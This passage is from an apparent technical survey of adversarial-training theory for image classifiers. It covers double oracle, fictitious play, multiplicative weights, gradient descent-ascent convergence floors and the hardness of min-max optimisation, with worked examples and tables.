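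No method can do much better in general. One example is a family of 1,024 cut-off rules, where rule i answers "yes" to the first i inputs on a line and "no" to the rest. A lower bound from the same paper implies that, for some choice of allowed inputs, any learner must query the oracle at least five times, even if it knows exactly how often each clean example occurs. If the cut-off can take any real value, the family has infinite Littlestone dimension, and Montasser and colleagues show that an oracle of this kind isn't enough to learn it.

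The guarantees weaken if every candidate model sometimes fails. A variant based on weighted voting reaches a worst-case error of at most twice that of the best model, plus ε. For example, if the best model fails on 10% of examples, the bound is 20% plus ε. Another algorithm removes the factor of two, but its upper bound on the number of oracle queries grows exponentially with the number of training examples.

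### Imperfect attackers against an eliminating learner

Montasser and colleagues also prove two results for attackers that miss some failures. In the first, the developer updates a deployed model after every successful attack. With an optimal update rule, the Littlestone dimension still limits the total number of successes, whatever the attacker does and however it changes. In the 1,024-candidate example, the limit is 10 over the whole life of the system. The developer must notice every success and learn the right answer, and the theorem doesn't limit when the successes occur. A weak attacker might succeed twice and then find nothing for years, while a stronger one could still succeed up to eight more times.

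The second result covers a developer who finishes training before release. The developer attacks the model on fresh examples, updates it after each success, and releases the first version that survives a long enough run of attacks. In the 1,024-candidate example, there are at most ten updates and therefore at most 11 versions. A version that fails on more than 5% of attacks has less than a 0.45% chance of surviving 106 in a row. The chance of releasing a version that fails this often is therefore below 5%, and the whole process takes at most 1,166 attacks.

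This guarantee covers only future attacks by the same attacker using the same method. Montasser and colleagues point out that another attacker may succeed far more often against the released model. The proof also assumes that some candidate resists the training attacker completely, a condition that is easier to meet when that attacker is weak. The attacker gap does not appear in the bound because the theorem does not bound the worst-case loss.

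### Growing a store of models and attacks

A developer who trains neural networks cannot test every candidate model, but can train a new one against a given collection of attacks. The double oracle algorithm, from McMahan, Gordon and Blum's *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), uses this kind of step. It keeps a store of models and a store of attacks. Each round, it solves the game restricted to the two stores, which gives a mixture of models and a mixture of attacks. The attacker then adds the best attack on the mixture of models, and the trainer adds the best model against the mixture of attacks.

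The new entries also give a limit on how far the mixture is from optimal. The mixture's loss under the best new attack is its worst-case loss, which is an upper limit on v. The best new model's loss against the mixture of attacks is a lower limit. When the two limits are within ε of each other, the mixture is within ε of optimal. If the attacker falls short of the best attack by g in the final round, the upper limit is too low by g, so the mixture is only guaranteed to be within ε + g. Shortfalls in earlier rounds may delay the finish but, unlike with multiplicative weights, they don't weaken the guarantee.

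If both sides find exact best responses, the algorithm must end, because each round before the last adds a new model or attack and there are finitely many of both. McMahan and colleagues tested it on a robot that had to cross a room while an opponent placed hidden sensors. On seven versions of the problem, it finished in 14 to 47 rounds. On one version it took 18 seconds, while solving the whole game at once took 8,713 seconds, although the slower method was also running short of memory.

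*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) shows that the algorithm can also be extremely slow. In its example, both players pick a number and the higher one wins, with a double prize for winning by exactly one. Rescaled to losses between 0 and 1, with models and attacks numbered from 0 to 1,023, model k has a loss of 1 against attack k + 1, 0.75 against any higher attack, 0.5 against attack k, and at most 0.25 against lower attacks. Model 1,023 is optimal, with a worst-case loss of 0.5. If the stores of models and attacks both start with only the number 0, every round adds just the next number to each. The developer's worst-case loss stays at 1 for 1,022 rounds, by which point the developer is relying on model 1,022, and falls to 0.5 in the next round.

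With 2^20 numbers, or about a million, double oracle would take 1,048,575 rounds, while multiplicative weights would come within 0.05 of optimal in 2,773. These counts understate the work multiplicative weights requires, because it would have to test a million candidates in each round. Zhang and Sandholm show that a game with about k states can encode 2^k numbers, so double oracle's round count can be exponential in the size of the game's description. Storing only attacks that raise the loss by some minimum amount does not help in this game, because every new attack raises it a lot.

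They note that double oracle usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds in practice, even in games far too large to enumerate. Existing theory does not yet explain this. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) studies an extension of the algorithm, proves that it finishes if every response is exact, and describes bounding the number of rounds in general games as challenging.

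Some developers want a single model rather than a mixture. In *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (2009), Mutapcic and Boyd alternate between choosing a solution that does well on the stored worst cases and searching for a new worst case to add. With the list of 1,024 candidates, the developer would pick the one whose highest loss over the stored attacks is lowest. A perfect attacker would then add the worst attack on that candidate to the store. By round 1,025 at the latest, the developer must pick a candidate for the second time. The store already contains that candidate's worst attack, and every other candidate's highest loss over the stored attacks is at least as high, so no other model on the list has a lower worst-case loss.

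If the attacker is imperfect, picking a candidate a second time no longer proves that it is the best, but its worst-case loss exceeds the lowest on the list by at most the attacker's gap on that candidate. Mutapcic and Boyd prove convergence with an exact worst-case search for convex problems, in which the loss has no hump along a straight line between two solutions. With an approximate search, they report that the method seems to work very well in practice, subject to the search's errors.

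### Fictitious play

The developer doesn't need to solve a game in every round if all past attacks get equal weight. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, the trainer picks the best model against the average of all past attacks, and the attacker picks the best attack against the average of all past models. The trainer's step resembles full retraining on every attack so far. The attacker's step is less familiar, because attackers in adversarial training usually target only the newest model.

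Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game, but her argument gives a very weak rate. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the distance from equilibrium falls like 1/√t after t rounds, as it does with multiplicative weights. The usual measure of that distance is the duality gap, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. The developer's worst-case loss exceeds v by at most the duality gap.

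Daskalakis and Pan (*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, 2014) found a game that converges much more slowly, but only if an adversary chooses among a player's equally good responses. With a fixed tie-breaking rule, the same game converges at Karlin's rate. Wang (*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, 2025) found a slow game with ten choices per player and no ties after the first round. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, 2026) extended this to games in which the gap falls like t^(−1/k), for any whole number k ≥ 2. Each player has (k + 1)² − 5 choices, which is 1,019 when k = 31, just within the list of 1,024.

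| Result | Game | Duality gap after t rounds | Rounds needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karlin's conjecture | Any | t^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| Wang | 10 choices each, no ties | t^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| Abernethy and colleagues, k = 31 | 1,019 choices each, no ties | t^(−1/31) | 2.1 billion times as many |
| Daskalakis and Pan | 1,024 choices each, adversarial ties | t^(−1/1,024) | about 10^308 times as many |
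| Upper limit from Robinson's proof | Any with 1,024 choices each | t^(−1/2,046) | about 10^616 times as many |

In rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play starts with one round of rock, then three of paper, five of scissors and seven of rock. The delay arises because the opponent's average changes more slowly as the history grows, so each response stays the best one for longer. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, the duality gap still falls like 1/√t and is about 0.044 after 900 rounds. Wang couples three copies of the game so that progress in one copy undoes progress in the others.

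These games are specially constructed, and there is no evidence that adversarial training resembles them. Abernethy and colleagues note that experiments had long supported Karlin's rate and that proofs exist for some families of games. The constructions rule out a general guarantee at that rate for training against the plain average of past attacks. Multiplicative weights achieves that guarantee by spreading its weight over all candidates that have done nearly as well as the best, instead of switching entirely to the leader.

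A developer also can't rely on the averages to stop moving. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives examples of games in which the averages approach the set of equilibria but never settle on one of them, no matter how the players break ties.

### Discarding old attacks

Keeping all past attacks takes more resources each round, and the standard training loop for image classifiers discards them after a single update. In the example with 1,023 flawed candidates and one perfect one, suppose the developer stores only the latest attack and deploys any candidate that withstands it. Attack 1 breaks candidate 1, so the developer switches to candidate 2. Attack 2 breaks candidate 2 and replaces attack 1 in storage, so the developer can go back to candidate 1. This cycle can continue forever, with every attack succeeding, even though candidate 1,024 never fails.

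In this example, a larger store only lengthens the cycle unless it can hold 1,023 attacks. A developer who stores only the latest 100 attacks can rotate endlessly through 101 candidates, each of which fails only on the attack that has just dropped out of the store. Zhang and Sandholm note that players who respond only to the opponent's previous choice, like those in the two-by-two game, cannot converge when every equilibrium requires randomising.

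Forgetting earlier rounds weakens the guarantee for multiplicative weights. Suppose the developer resets all weights to 1 after every R rounds and uses the best step size for R rounds. The regret bound then applies to each block of R rounds separately, so the upper bound on the excess over v stays at √(ln N / 2R), however many blocks follow. With 1,024 candidates and a reset every 100 rounds, this bound never falls below 0.186.

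Multiplicative weights can delete each attack after testing the candidates on it, because the 1,024 weights record how every candidate has done so far. Halving needs only the list of remaining candidates. A neural network in training has only its current parameters and no such record of the alternatives, so the proofs do not carry over to a loop that discards its attacks or to one that rebuilds its store in every round, as Akhondzadeh and colleagues do. Such loops may still work well, but that would have to be because of some property of the models or attacks that these proofs do not use. Mutapcic and Boyd give variants of their method that store less data.

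### An imperfect trainer

Double oracle and fictitious play also assume that the trainer finds the best model against a given mixture of attacks, which no one can guarantee for neural networks. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) assumes only that the trainer returns a model whose loss is at most α times the lowest possible loss against that mixture, for some fixed α of at least 1.

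They swap the roles in the earlier proof. The list now contains m attacks, and multiplicative weights gives more weight to attacks that did more damage. In round t, the trainer responds to the current mixture of attacks q_t with a model θ_t, which can come from an infinite family. The regret bound, applied to the attacker, gives the first inequality:

$$\max_a\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}M(\theta_t,a)\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}M(\theta_t,q_t)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{2T}}\ \le\ \alpha v+\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{2T}}$$

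The second holds because some model has a loss of at most v against any fixed mixture of attacks, so the trainer's model has a loss of at most αv. The left side is the worst-case loss, over the m attacks, of a mixture that uses each of the T models equally often. With 1,024 attacks, v = 0.04 and α = 1.5, this loss is at most 0.11 after 1,387 rounds. More rounds can lower the bound towards 0.06, but not below it. If the trainer's loss instead exceeds the lowest loss by a fixed amount, such as 0.02 on average, that amount is added to the bound, as the attacker's average gap was before.

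The bound does not cover attacks outside the list, and its mixture consists of 1,387 separately trained models. Chen and colleagues show that one model is enough when the losses are convex and the average of any two allowed solutions is also allowed, because the developer can then average the solutions into one. Neural networks do not meet this condition. Each round also requires a complete training run, and *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (2016) notes that the computation for a full solution in each round can be prohibitive even for convex problems. It instead replaces the full solution with a gradient update, which takes much less computation.

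## Rates for gradient updates against a nearly optimal attacker

In the standard training loop for neural networks, each round takes a gradient step to reduce the loss on the attacked inputs. A proof that this step also reduces the worst-case loss φ(θ) must relate the gradients of the two losses and bound the error from suboptimal attacks.

### Danskin's theorem

Write x\*(θ) for the allowed input that does the most damage to the model with parameters θ, on an example whose right answer is y. If the loss varies smoothly and x\*(θ) is the only best attack, then for this example

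$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,x^*(\theta),y)$$

Danskin's theorem gives the gradient of the worst-case loss without a term for how the worst input changes with θ, so the training code can treat the attacked picture as a fixed input.

To see why with a single parameter, suppose θ increases by a small amount h. The old best attack is still available, so φ rises by at least as much as the loss on that attack. The new best attack was also available before the change, so φ rises by at most as much as the loss on the new attack. As h shrinks, the new attack approaches the old one, and both bounds, divided by h, approach the same slope.

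*Amata* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which the loss is θ²/2 − (x − θ)²/(θ² + 1) and the original input is x = 0. The best attack is x = θ, which removes the second term and leaves a worst-case loss of θ²/2. The slope of this worst-case loss is θ, the same as the slope of the original loss with x held fixed at the best attack. Training on these attacks leads to θ = 0, where the worst-case loss is zero. Without an attacker, training from almost any starting point ends near θ = ±0.64, where the worst-case loss is about 0.21.

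If several attacks tie for best, φ can have a kink, and a gradient step based on only one of them may go in the wrong direction. In the earlier one-parameter model with shifts of up to 1.2, θ = 0 is optimal, and every allowed input is equally bad there. If the attacker returns x = 2.2, the slope is 1.1, and the resulting step moves the model away from the optimum.

### From the attack's score to the gradient error

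When Wang and colleagues estimate how much further an attack x̂ could raise the loss, they assume that the loss keeps its current slope all the way to the most damaging corner of the allowed box. Their estimate, or score, is

$$c(\hat x)=\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ \big\langle x'-\hat x,\ \nabla_x\ell(\theta,\hat x,y)\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets multiply each pixel's move by the slope of the loss in that pixel and add up the results. Suppose a picture has two pixels, and the attacker may raise or lower each by up to 0.1. It has raised the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.05, and the slopes there are 3 and −1. The first pixel is already at its most damaging limit, so it contributes 0. The second does the most damage at 0.1 below its original value, a move of −0.15, and multiplying that by the slope of −1 gives a score of 0.15.

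The score is zero if the loss is flat at x̂, or if every pixel has moved as far as the attack allows in the direction in which the loss slopes upward. On CIFAR10, Wang and colleagues sorted attacked test pictures into 20 groups by score, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with lower scores had lower accuracy and higher loss.

To turn a low score into a statement about the best attack, the proof assumes that the attacker's problem is μ-strongly concave. This means that, along any straight line through the box, the slope of the loss falls by at least μ per unit of distance, so the loss has only one peak. Let d be the distance from x̂ to x\*. At x\*, moving towards x̂ cannot raise the loss. The slope at x̂ in the direction of x\* must therefore be at least μd, and following that slope for the whole distance would raise the loss by at least μd². The score is at least this large. If it is at most δ, then

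$$\lVert\hat x-x^*\rVert\le\sqrt{\delta/\mu}$$

If the model's gradient changes by at most L when the input moves by one unit, the gradient computed in training is within L√(δ/μ) of the true gradient of φ.

Because of the square root, an attack can nearly maximize the loss and still give a poor gradient. A concave loss never rises faster than its current slope predicts, so an attack with a score of 0.01 has an attacker gap of at most 0.01. But with L = 10 and μ = 1, that attack may be 0.1 away from the best one, and the gradient may be wrong by 1.

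### The floor under the slope

The slope of φ also changes at a limited rate. Under the assumptions of Wang and colleagues, it changes by at most β when θ moves by one unit, where

$$\beta=\frac{L\,L_{x\theta}}{\mu}+L_{\theta\theta}$$

Here L_{xθ} bounds how fast the attacker's gradient changes with θ, and L_{θθ} bounds how fast the model's gradient changes with θ. The best attack moves by at most L_{xθ}/μ when θ moves by one unit, which explains the first term.

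Suppose for now that the code uses every training example in each round and takes a step of size 1/β. The standard argument for gradient descent with an error in the gradient then gives

$$\varphi(\theta_{t+1})\le\varphi(\theta_t)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\left(\lVert\nabla\varphi(\theta_t)\rVert^2-\frac{L^2\delta}{\mu}\right)$$

A round always lowers the worst-case loss if the squared slope is above L²δ/μ. With L = 10, μ = 1, δ = 0.01 and β = 100, this threshold is 1, and a round that starts at a slope of 2 lowers the loss by at least 0.015. Once the slope falls below 1, the inequality no longer rules out a round that raises the loss.

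In practice, each update uses a random batch of examples, which adds noise with variance σ² to the gradient. For a step size η of at most 1/β, Wang and colleagues show that, on average over the choice of batch,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\varphi(\theta_{t+1})]\le\varphi(\theta_t)-\frac{\eta}{2}\lVert\nabla\varphi(\theta_t)\rVert^2+\eta\,\frac{L^2\delta}{\mu}+\beta\eta^2\sigma^2$$

They add up this inequality over T rounds. All the values of φ cancel except the first and the last, and φ cannot fall by more than Δ, the amount by which it starts above its lowest value. Dividing by ηT/2 and choosing η = √(Δ/(Tβσ²)) gives their theorem:

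$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\varphi(\theta_t)\rVert^2\ \le\ 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\beta\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L^2\delta}{\mu}$$

The first term shrinks like 1/√T. The second, the floor, does not depend on T at all. With L = 10 and μ = 1, a score of δ = 0.01 leaves a floor of 2, and a floor of 0.01 requires δ = 0.00005. The table gives the whole bound on the average squared slope for β = 100, σ = 1 and Δ = 1:

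| Rounds | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.40 | 0.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.04 | 0.05 |
| 16,000,000 | 2.01 | 0.02 |

A small example shows that the floor is a real obstacle. Let the loss be 10θs − s²/2, where the attacker chooses a shift s between −0.1 and 0.1. This loss has L = 10 and μ = 1. Suppose θ = 0.01 and the attacker returns s = 0. The slope of the loss in s is 0.1 and the largest possible move is 0.1, so the attack's score is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The slope in θ is zero at s = 0, so the model does not move, and every later round repeats this one. The best attack is s = 0.1, where the slope in θ is 1. The squared slope of the worst-case loss stays at 1 in every round, which equals L²δ/μ.

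More attack steps would help here, and under strong concavity few are needed, because each step of gradient ascent cuts the remaining error by a roughly constant factor. If each step halves the score, eight extra steps per round reduce it from 0.01 to below 0.00005.

These constants come from a corrected version of Wang and colleagues' proof, after a reader, Jiaojiao Fan, found a bug in the original. Ye and colleagues state a bound of the same form with a floor of 5L²δ², where δ is the distance to the best attack instead of the score. At a distance of 0.1, their floor is 5, but the argument above shows that 2 is enough.

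Strong concavity is the hardest assumption to justify. Even the logistic loss of a linear classifier is convex in the attacker's perturbation, so no μ above zero satisfies the assumption. Wang and colleagues support it by citing work on distributional robustness, but the attacker in that work solves a different problem.

### A penalty that creates strong concavity

In that work, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, drop the hard limit on the attacker's changes and charge for distance instead. With half the squared distance as the cost, the attacker solves

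$$\psi_\gamma(\theta,x,y)=\max_{x'}\Big[\ell(\theta,x',y)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert x'-x\rVert^2\Big]$$

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most M per unit of distance. The loss can then curve upwards by at most M, while the penalty curves downwards by γ. If γ is larger than M, the expression in brackets is strongly concave with μ = γ − M, even if the loss is not concave.

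However, a large γ weakens the attacker by limiting how far it moves each input. At the best attack, the slope of the loss equals γ times the distance moved. If that slope never exceeds 1, an attacker with γ = 4 moves an input by at most 0.25, and any attacker with γ above 3 moves it by less than a third. Lowering γ towards M strengthens the attacker but reduces μ, which raises the floor.

The convergence theorem of Sinha and colleagues has the same form as the later one by Wang and colleagues. The average squared slope of the penalised loss is at most the sum of a term that shrinks like 1/√T and a floor of 2L²ε/(γ − M). The floor is proportional to ε, the amount by which the attack falls short of the penalised maximum.

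The penalty also gives an upper limit on the worst-case loss, which running attacks cannot provide. Take any attack whose average cost over the examples is at most ρ. Its average loss is its average penalised loss plus γ times its average cost, so

$$\text{average loss under attack}\ \le\ \text{average of }\psi_\gamma+\gamma\rho$$

This covers both an attacker who spreads a budget unevenly over the examples and one with the same limit on each. It holds for any γ, but it requires the true value of ψ_γ, which is easy to find only when the attacker's problem is concave. To cover new examples as well, Sinha and colleagues add a term that shrinks as the training set grows. They concede that the resulting bounds may be too large for security-critical applications.

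The experiments used smooth units instead of the usual ReLU units, which have a kink, because the proof needs a finite M and finding the worst input is NP-hard for ReLU networks. On MNIST, the penalised problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training examples, so even at this penalty the assumption did not hold for all of them. Every training method compared produced networks that classified at least 99% of clean digits correctly. The penalised method matched or beat PGD training when the test attacks were too small to notice, but it did worse against large changes, which the theory does not cover.

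### Weak attacks first

So far, the attacker has met the same standard δ in every round. If the standard in round t is δ_t instead, the proof of Wang and colleagues still holds, with the average of the δ_t replacing δ in the floor. Weak attacks raise this average, but a developer can exclude early ones by starting the count at a later round and measuring Δ from the model at that point. Those early attacks then affect the bound only through the model's loss when the count starts.

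In 2019, Wang and colleagues found that using weak attacks early in training even made the finished network more robust. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR10 for 120 epochs (passes through the training set). Ten-step attacks scored much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so strong attacks were easiest to find when the network had learned little. Replacing them with a one-step attack for the first 20 epochs improved robustness and raised the share of attacks late in training with scores between 0 and 0.1 from under 30% to over 35%.

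They turned this into a method called dynamic training. The required score starts at 0.5 and falls in a straight line to zero at epoch 100. The search on each picture stops as soon as its score meets the current requirement, or after ten steps. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR10 test pictures under a 20-step attack and under a 30-step version of the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which pursues a different objective:

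| Network and training | Clean | 20-step | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers, standard | 66.3% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| Eight layers, dynamic | 72.2% | 42.4% | 37.3% |
| WideResNet, standard | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| WideResNet, dynamic | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |

On WideResNet, a much larger network, the gain was almost three percentage points under the 20-step attack but only half a point under C&W. The theorem does not explain either gain, since a weaker attack can only raise the floor. Wang and colleagues conjecture that very hard examples early in training push the network towards overly complex features. Most late attacks in the experiment with one-step early attacks also had scores above 0.1. With L = 10 and μ = 1, δ = 0.1 would leave a floor of 20, so the proof gives little indication of how good these networks should be.

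Ye and colleagues used the same idea to save time. Their method, Amata, raises the number of attack steps steadily during training and makes each step smaller. They ran it and its rivals on the same machine for 100 epochs of CIFAR10:

| Attack during training | Clean | 20-step | C&W | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps throughout | 90.2% | 31.7% | 13.4% | 1.9 hours |
| 10 steps throughout | 85.3% | 47.3% | 51.7% | 6.4 hours |
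| Dynamic training | 85.3% | 47.8% | 47.7% | 7.3 hours |
| Amata, from 2 to 10 steps | 85.5% | 47.6% | 52.9% | 4.0 hours |

A two-step attack was too weak to use throughout training, but it did no visible harm at the start. Amata took 62% as long as ten-step training. Almost all of the saving comes from its shorter attacks, which average about six steps, so a round needs about seven passes through the network instead of 11, or 64% as many. Dynamic training took longer than the standard method here. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, Ye and colleagues combined a rising schedule with another fast training method and reached 30% accuracy under attack in 948 minutes instead of 1,318.

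Their theoretical case for the schedule is weaker than these measurements. In their example, with loss θ²/2 − (x − θ)²/(θ² + 1), the loss becomes steeper in x as θ approaches zero, and their optimal schedule uses more and more attack steps. But a single step of the size they derive reaches the best attack exactly. The number of steps rises only because they fix the product of step size and step count in advance. They also tried an exponential schedule on MNIST, and it did no better than a linear one.

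### One attack step per round

In their theorem, Wang and colleagues count rounds, and the attacker can take as many steps in each round as it needs to reach δ. In gradient descent-ascent, the attacker and the model each take one step per round, at the same time, and the attacker starts from its attack in the previous round. For adversarial training, this means storing an attack for every training example instead of starting afresh each round.

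Simultaneous gradient updates with equal step sizes can diverge. If the loss is θs and both players take steps of size η, the new values are θ − ηs and s + ηθ. The sum of their squares grows by a factor of 1 + η² each round, so the pair spirals away from the equilibrium at zero until s reaches the attacker's limit.

*Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) proves that making the model's steps much smaller than the attacker's solves the problem if the loss is smooth and strongly concave in the attack. Let κ be the condition number, which is the gradient's maximum rate of change divided by the strong concavity constant μ. The paper sets the attacker's step to 16(κ + 1)² times the model's, or 1,936 times when κ = 10. The best attack then moves so slowly that one attack step per round is enough to follow it. There is no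 permanent floor, because the attack keeps improving as the model slows down.

The table shows how the number of gradient evaluations grows as the target slope ε shrinks, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column gives the cost of halving ε. "Sampled" means that the gradients come from random batches, and in the concave rows the slope is that of the Moreau envelope:

| Method | Attacker's problem | Evaluations | Halving ε |
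|---|---|---|---|
| Descent-ascent | Strongly concave | κ²/ε² | 4 times |
| Descent-ascent, sampled | Strongly concave | κ³/ε⁴ | 16 times |
| Smoothed descent-ascent | Strongly concave | κ/ε² | 4 times |
| Lower limit for any gradient method | Strongly concave | √κ/ε² | 4 times |
| Descent-ascent | Concave | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times |
| Descent-ascent, sampled | Concave | 1/ε⁸ | 256 times |
| Best known methods | Concave | 1/ε³ | 8 times |

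The descent-ascent rates first appeared in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019). The later paper adds rates for losses with kinks, such as those of ReLU networks, for which the number of evaluations grows like 1/ε⁶ even when the attacker's problem is strongly concave.

Taking one attack step per round, as descent-ascent does, only slightly lowers the guaranteed bound on total attack steps compared with a thorough search. If each gradient uses every training example, training against a thorough attacker takes a number of rounds proportional to κ/ε², with about κ ln(1/ε) attack steps in each. The total is κ²/ε² times a logarithm, almost the same as for descent-ascent. Smoothing reduces the κ² to κ by adding a penalty that keeps θ close to a slowly moving average of its earlier values. Lin and colleagues report that this result holds without strong concavity,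 under a weaker condition that limits how flat the loss can be away from its maximum. Methods with a separate inner search match the lower limit of √κ/ε² up to logarithms, but they are more complicated.

If the attacker's problem is concave but not strongly concave, many attacks can tie for best, and a small change in θ can change the best attack a lot. One attacker step per round may then leave the attack far from optimal, so the model must take much smaller steps. This is why the rate goes from 1/ε² to 1/ε⁶. All of these rates require concavity, because in general it is NP-hard even to decide whether an approximate min-max point exists.

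### What a small slope leaves open

The theorems bound an average over rounds, so they don't guarantee anything about the last model. Lin and colleagues return the model from a random round. If the average squared slope is 0.02, that model has at least an even chance of a squared slope below 0.04. They note that practitioners usually stop when the learning curve flattens. With an imperfect attacker, that curve shows the attacked loss, which was completely flat in the example where the model stayed at θ = 0.01.

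The size of the slope also depends on the units of the parameters. Measuring every weight in units ten times as large makes the slope ten times as large without changing the model or its failures, so a target such as ε = 0.1 does not correspond to any particular failure rate.

If the worst-case loss is convex, it exceeds its lowest value by at most the slope times the distance to the best parameters. With a slope of 0.14 and a distance of 10, for example, the excess is at most 1.4. The worst-case loss of a neural network is not convex, so a small slope gives no such limit. The WideResNet that Wang and colleagues trained with their dynamic method still got more than half of the test pictures wrong under the 20-step attack. A proof that its slope was zero would not have shown whether other weights could do better.

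## When the attacker can get stuck in a local optimum

The gradient rates above assume that the attacker's problem is concave, so a search that keeps increasing the loss reaches the best attack. A deep network's loss has many local maxima over its inputs, and the search can stop at a low one. A model with two parameters, u and v, is enough to show the harm. The attacker picks a shift s between −1 and 1, and the loss is s² + 2us + v.

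Suppose u = 0.5 and v = 1. The best attack is s = 1, with a loss of 3. An attacker who starts at s = −1 finds that every small move lowers the loss, so it stays there, at a loss of 1. Training with a step size of 0.1 then lowers the loss on the wrong attack. If the attacker starts again from s = −1 in every round, the losses are:

| Rounds completed | u | v | Attacked loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
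| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

In the last row, small moves away from s = −1 raise the loss for the first time, so the attacker climbs to s = 1. Until then, the attacked loss falls while the worst-case loss rises in every round.

Mądry and colleagues defend training on such local peaks by treating each one as the best attack within a smaller allowed set, so a training step against it lowers the worst-case loss over that set. In the example, the first round lowers the worst-case loss over shifts between −1 and −0.5 from 1 to 0.5, but it gives no protection against s = 1. Random restarts would help here. When u = 0.5, 75% of starting points lead to s = 1, so ten independent starts would all miss it only about once in a million searches. For a picture with thousands of colour values, nobody knows what share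 of starting points leads to the best attack.

### No fast method for every loss

Finding the best attack is NP-hard in general, so theorists have asked whether training can at least reach a pair of model and attack where neither side can do better by making a small move. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) defines a local equilibrium as a pair where neither player can gain ε or more by moving a distance of at most r. Such a pair always exists when r is small enough relative to ε, but may not exist when r is comparable to the whole range of choices.

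A local equilibrium can still leave the model with a higher worst-case loss than necessary. Suppose the model chooses x and the attacker chooses y, both between 0 and 1, and the loss is (x − y)². At x = y = 0.3 the loss is zero, and an attacker who moves by at most 0.07 can raise it by only 0.0049, so the pair is a local equilibrium for ε = 0.01 and r = 0.07. But an attacker who can move freely can choose y = 1 and cause a loss of 0.49, whereas a model at x = 0.5 would never lose more than 0.25.

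Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding even these pairs is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find. The standard example is a network of one-way streets with 2^N junctions, each with at most one street leading in and one leading out. If one junction has a street out but none in, following the streets from there eventually leads to a dead end, because the route can never return to a junction it has passed. But the route may have exponentially many junctions, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every such network. A method that quickly found local equilibria for every smooth loss would also quickly solve this problem and every other problem in PPAD, including finding Nash equilibria in general games.

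Ordinary minimisation is much easier than a two-player problem. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and every step lowers it by at least 0.001, there can be at most 1,000 steps. With two players, the attacker's steps raise the loss again, so this limit no longer holds. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) links the lack of a measure of progress to the cycling that practitioners often see.

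The 2020 result did not apply directly to adversarial training because its proof needed constraints that link the two players' choices. In adversarial training, the box of allowed changes around a picture does not depend on the model's weights. Linked constraints can make even very simple problems hard. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves PPAD-hardness for a loss that is linear in each player's choice when the players' constraints differ. In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni removed the need for linked constraints. Their proof builds a loss whose solutions encode a logic circuit. Each node corresponds to coordinates of both players and has the value 1 if the players' choices are far apart and 0 if they are close.

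In May 2026, *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues) added a bound that doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. It covers any algorithm that learns about the loss only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points. On some smooth losses, the number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of parameters, even if the required accuracy tightens only polynomially. The theorem doesn't specify the constant in the exponent, so it doesn't give the number of queries needed for a network of a particular size.

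Together, these results show that no polynomial bound on rounds holds for every smooth loss when neither side's problem has helpful structure. The proofs use losses constructed to be as hard as possible, so training on real networks may still settle quickly. The results are also about finding a model and attack that together satisfy the condition, whereas a developer only needs a good model. As the (x − y)² example shows, a pair can satisfy the condition even when the model is poor.

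### Several best attacks at once

Even if the attacker never gets stuck, a training step against its best attack may not lower the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues derive a corollary from Danskin's theorem that a small enough step against any best attack lowers the worst-case loss if the gradient at that attack is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

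The two-parameter model shows how this can happen. At u = 0 and v = 1, the attacks s = 1 and s = −1 both give the highest loss, 2. The gradient with respect to (u, v) is (2, 1) for s = 1 and (−2, 1) for s = −1. A gradient step of size η against s = 1 moves the model to u = −2η and v = 1 − η. The loss on s = 1 falls by 5η, but the loss on s = −1 rises by 3η. With η = 0.1, the worst-case loss rises from 2 to 2.3. A smaller η makes this rise smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

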